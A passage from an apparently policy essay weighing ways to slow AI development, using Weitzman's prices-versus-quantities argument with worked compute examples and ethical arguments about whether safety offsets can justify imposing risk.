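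Larsen and Dean think a year is "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover". They want governments to use the year to arrange something longer-lasting, such as the international deal in *AI 2040* or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement, Plan S. On Gan's figures, the risk would also remain high, at 40 per cent, even if the cap achieved as much as the one-year pause that Gan assumes.

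A milder restraint would require companies to wait longer before releasing finished models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this would probably preserve the American lead, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy. Testers would also have more time. But companies could keep building stronger systems internally, so the delay would protect the public from a released model without slowing research on the next one.

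Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, particularly because governments might regulate badly. They would limit any intervention to work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. A cap on capabilities research partly meets this concern, because it would leave customers more compute. But it would also cover a lot of harmless research, because Larsen and Dean count everything that makes AI more capable as capabilities research.

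Restraint can't replace safety work either. A year's delay achieves little if nobody uses it to learn how to control later systems. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports a major effort to restrain AI but disagrees with people who want the field to give up on technical progress. Its author thinks serious safety work is worthwhile even if the problem turns out to be hard, especially work on making AI that can do safety research.

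### When a fixed limit beats a price

Offsets and credits put a price on going over a limit. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains that whether a regulator should prefer a price to a fixed limit depends on how quickly the harm rises compared with how quickly the benefit to companies falls.

Suppose a regulator has to choose a rule for next year's compute before it knows whether demand will be high or low, and the two are equally likely. If demand is high, companies will value the first unit at $120 million and each further unit at $1 million less than the one before. If demand is low, they will value the first unit at $80 million, with the same decline for each further unit. Companies buy until the next unit is worth less to them than it costs.

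| Rule | Use if demand is high | Use if demand is low |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of $40 million a unit | 80 units | 40 units |
| Fixed limit of 60 units | 60 units | 60 units |

If every unit does $40 million of harm, the charge works perfectly, because companies use a unit only when it is worth more than the harm it does. The limit causes a $200 million loss whether demand is high or low. When demand is high, it blocks 20 units that are worth, on average, $10 million more than the harm they do. When demand is low, it allows 20 units that are worth, on average, $10 million less than their harm.

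Suppose instead that compute is harmless up to 70 units, and anything beyond that causes a $10 billion catastrophe. The charge, unlike the limit, leads to a catastrophe whenever demand is high. Raising the charge to $50 million would hold use to 70 units when demand is high, but companies would then use only 30 units when demand is low, although 70 would be safe. They would still cross the threshold if demand turned out higher than anyone expected. A fixed limit of 70 units is safe in every case and wastes much less.

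Applied to this example, Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a charge over a limit is

σ²(c − b) / 2c².

σ² measures the uncertainty about demand, c is how fast the value of each extra unit of compute falls, and b is how fast the harm from each extra unit rises. If each extra unit does the same harm, b is zero, and the formula gives 400 × 1 / 2, or $200 million in favour of the charge. When b is larger than c, the result is negative and the limit is better. The formula assumes that the value and harm of each extra unit change along straight lines. Harm that jumps at a threshold doesn't fit that assumption, but it is like an extremely large b.

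Permits pass this test if the danger depends on total compute, but a danger from single large training runs requires a limit on each run. Offsets fail in both cases. Suppose the limit is 60 units, but the regulator accepts safety credits that cost $40 million each. When demand is high, companies buy 20 credits and use 80 units, as they would under the charge, and cross the threshold at 70. Even excellent safety work prevents this catastrophe only if it raises the threshold above 80.

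A critic could reply, correctly in theory, that a charge on extra units makes sense if nobody knows where the threshold is, because expected harm can then rise steadily. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 150 units. Each unit beyond 50 then adds a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion, or $100 million of expected harm. But companies in the example would pay at most $70 million for each of those units, so the correct charge would stop them at 50, just as a limit would. If the possible loss is human extinction, the correct charge is higher still.

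A government can use different tools for AI research and deployment. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof recommends layered restrictions on compute for research and a tax on deployment based on the model's capability. That division makes sense if research could lead to a sudden jump in danger while harms from deployment, such as lost jobs, grow gradually with use.

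### Whose risk goes up

Relying on a safety offset could be wrong even if the offset is genuine, arrives in time and is exactly the right size. Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity ask in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022) whether a person can make an excessively risky act permissible by pairing it with another act that reduces risk by the same amount. They conclude that this works only in some cases. In *Moral Offsetting* (2019), Thomas Foerster examines the broader question of which moral theories allow good acts to make up for bad ones, as when someone who eats meat donates to an animal charity.

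On the view that we must always do as much good as possible, offsetting a harm is not enough. A meat eater who donates does better than one who doesn't, but would do better still by also giving up meat. By the same standard, a developer should fund safety work and also avoid the added risk. On a less demanding view, people only have to avoid making the world worse overall, so the developer may offset the risk instead of avoiding it.

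Neither view depends on who bears the risk. Suppose a company builds a chemical plant in a valley, which raises each resident's yearly chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. It also strengthens an old dam above the valley, which lowers each resident's chance by the same amount. Everyone is as safe as before, and it's hard to see whom the company has wronged. Suppose instead that it strengthens a dam above a different valley, which lowers the risk by the same amount for the same number of people. The expected number of deaths is still unchanged, but the people near the plant are in more danger and have received nothing in return.

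Each resident near the plant knows that their own chance of dying has gone up. A defender of the offset might reply that only the expected number of deaths should count, because nobody knows who will die in either valley. On that view, the company could also impose a 10 per cent chance of death on one person, as long as it lowered the risk to 1,000 others by 1 in 10,000 each. Hardly anyone would accept that, even though the expected number of deaths would stay the same.

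Without exceptions, a ban on raising anyone's risk would rule out ordinary activities such as driving, which endangers strangers. Driving can be justified because most people on the road both create this risk and benefit from others being free to drive, each trip adds very little danger, and insurance pays many of the victims. Vaccines are even easier to justify. A vaccine may harm a few children, but if it lowers every child's overall risk, as judged beforehand, parents can accept it for their own child's sake. The risks of advanced AI are much more one-sided, because a few companies create them, most of the people exposed have no say, and nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction.

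Defenders of AI offsets also have their best reply when the risk is extinction. If the added risk and the reduction both affect everyone's survival, the same people gain and lose, as when the company strengthened the dam above its own plant. A developer that raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point and actually lowered it by one percentage point elsewhere would leave each person's chance of survival unchanged.

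That reply applies only when the safety work reduces the same danger that the developer increases. A developer that made cyberattacks on hospitals more likely and paid for protection against pandemics could easily shift harm from some people to others. A delay can also shift harm, since work that makes AI safer in 2040 does not help someone who dies because of a model released in 2027.

A developer may also owe some of the safety work already. If the company itself had built the dam badly, it would have to repair it whether or not it wanted a chemical plant, and it couldn't use the repair to justify a new danger. Similarly, a developer that has built a model nobody can evaluate properly arguably has to find out whether the model is safe before earning credit for anything. Critics could object that this would leave developers with very little to earn credits for, which is probably true at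 present, but a developer that had met its obligations could still earn them by doing more than it owed.

A final objection applies even when everyone bears the same risks. The safety work alone would have made everyone safer, but the developer uses up that improvement by expanding for its own profit. The developer can reply that it would never have paid for the work without permission to expand. This is sometimes true, but it is a weaker defense when a government can require the safety work anyway.
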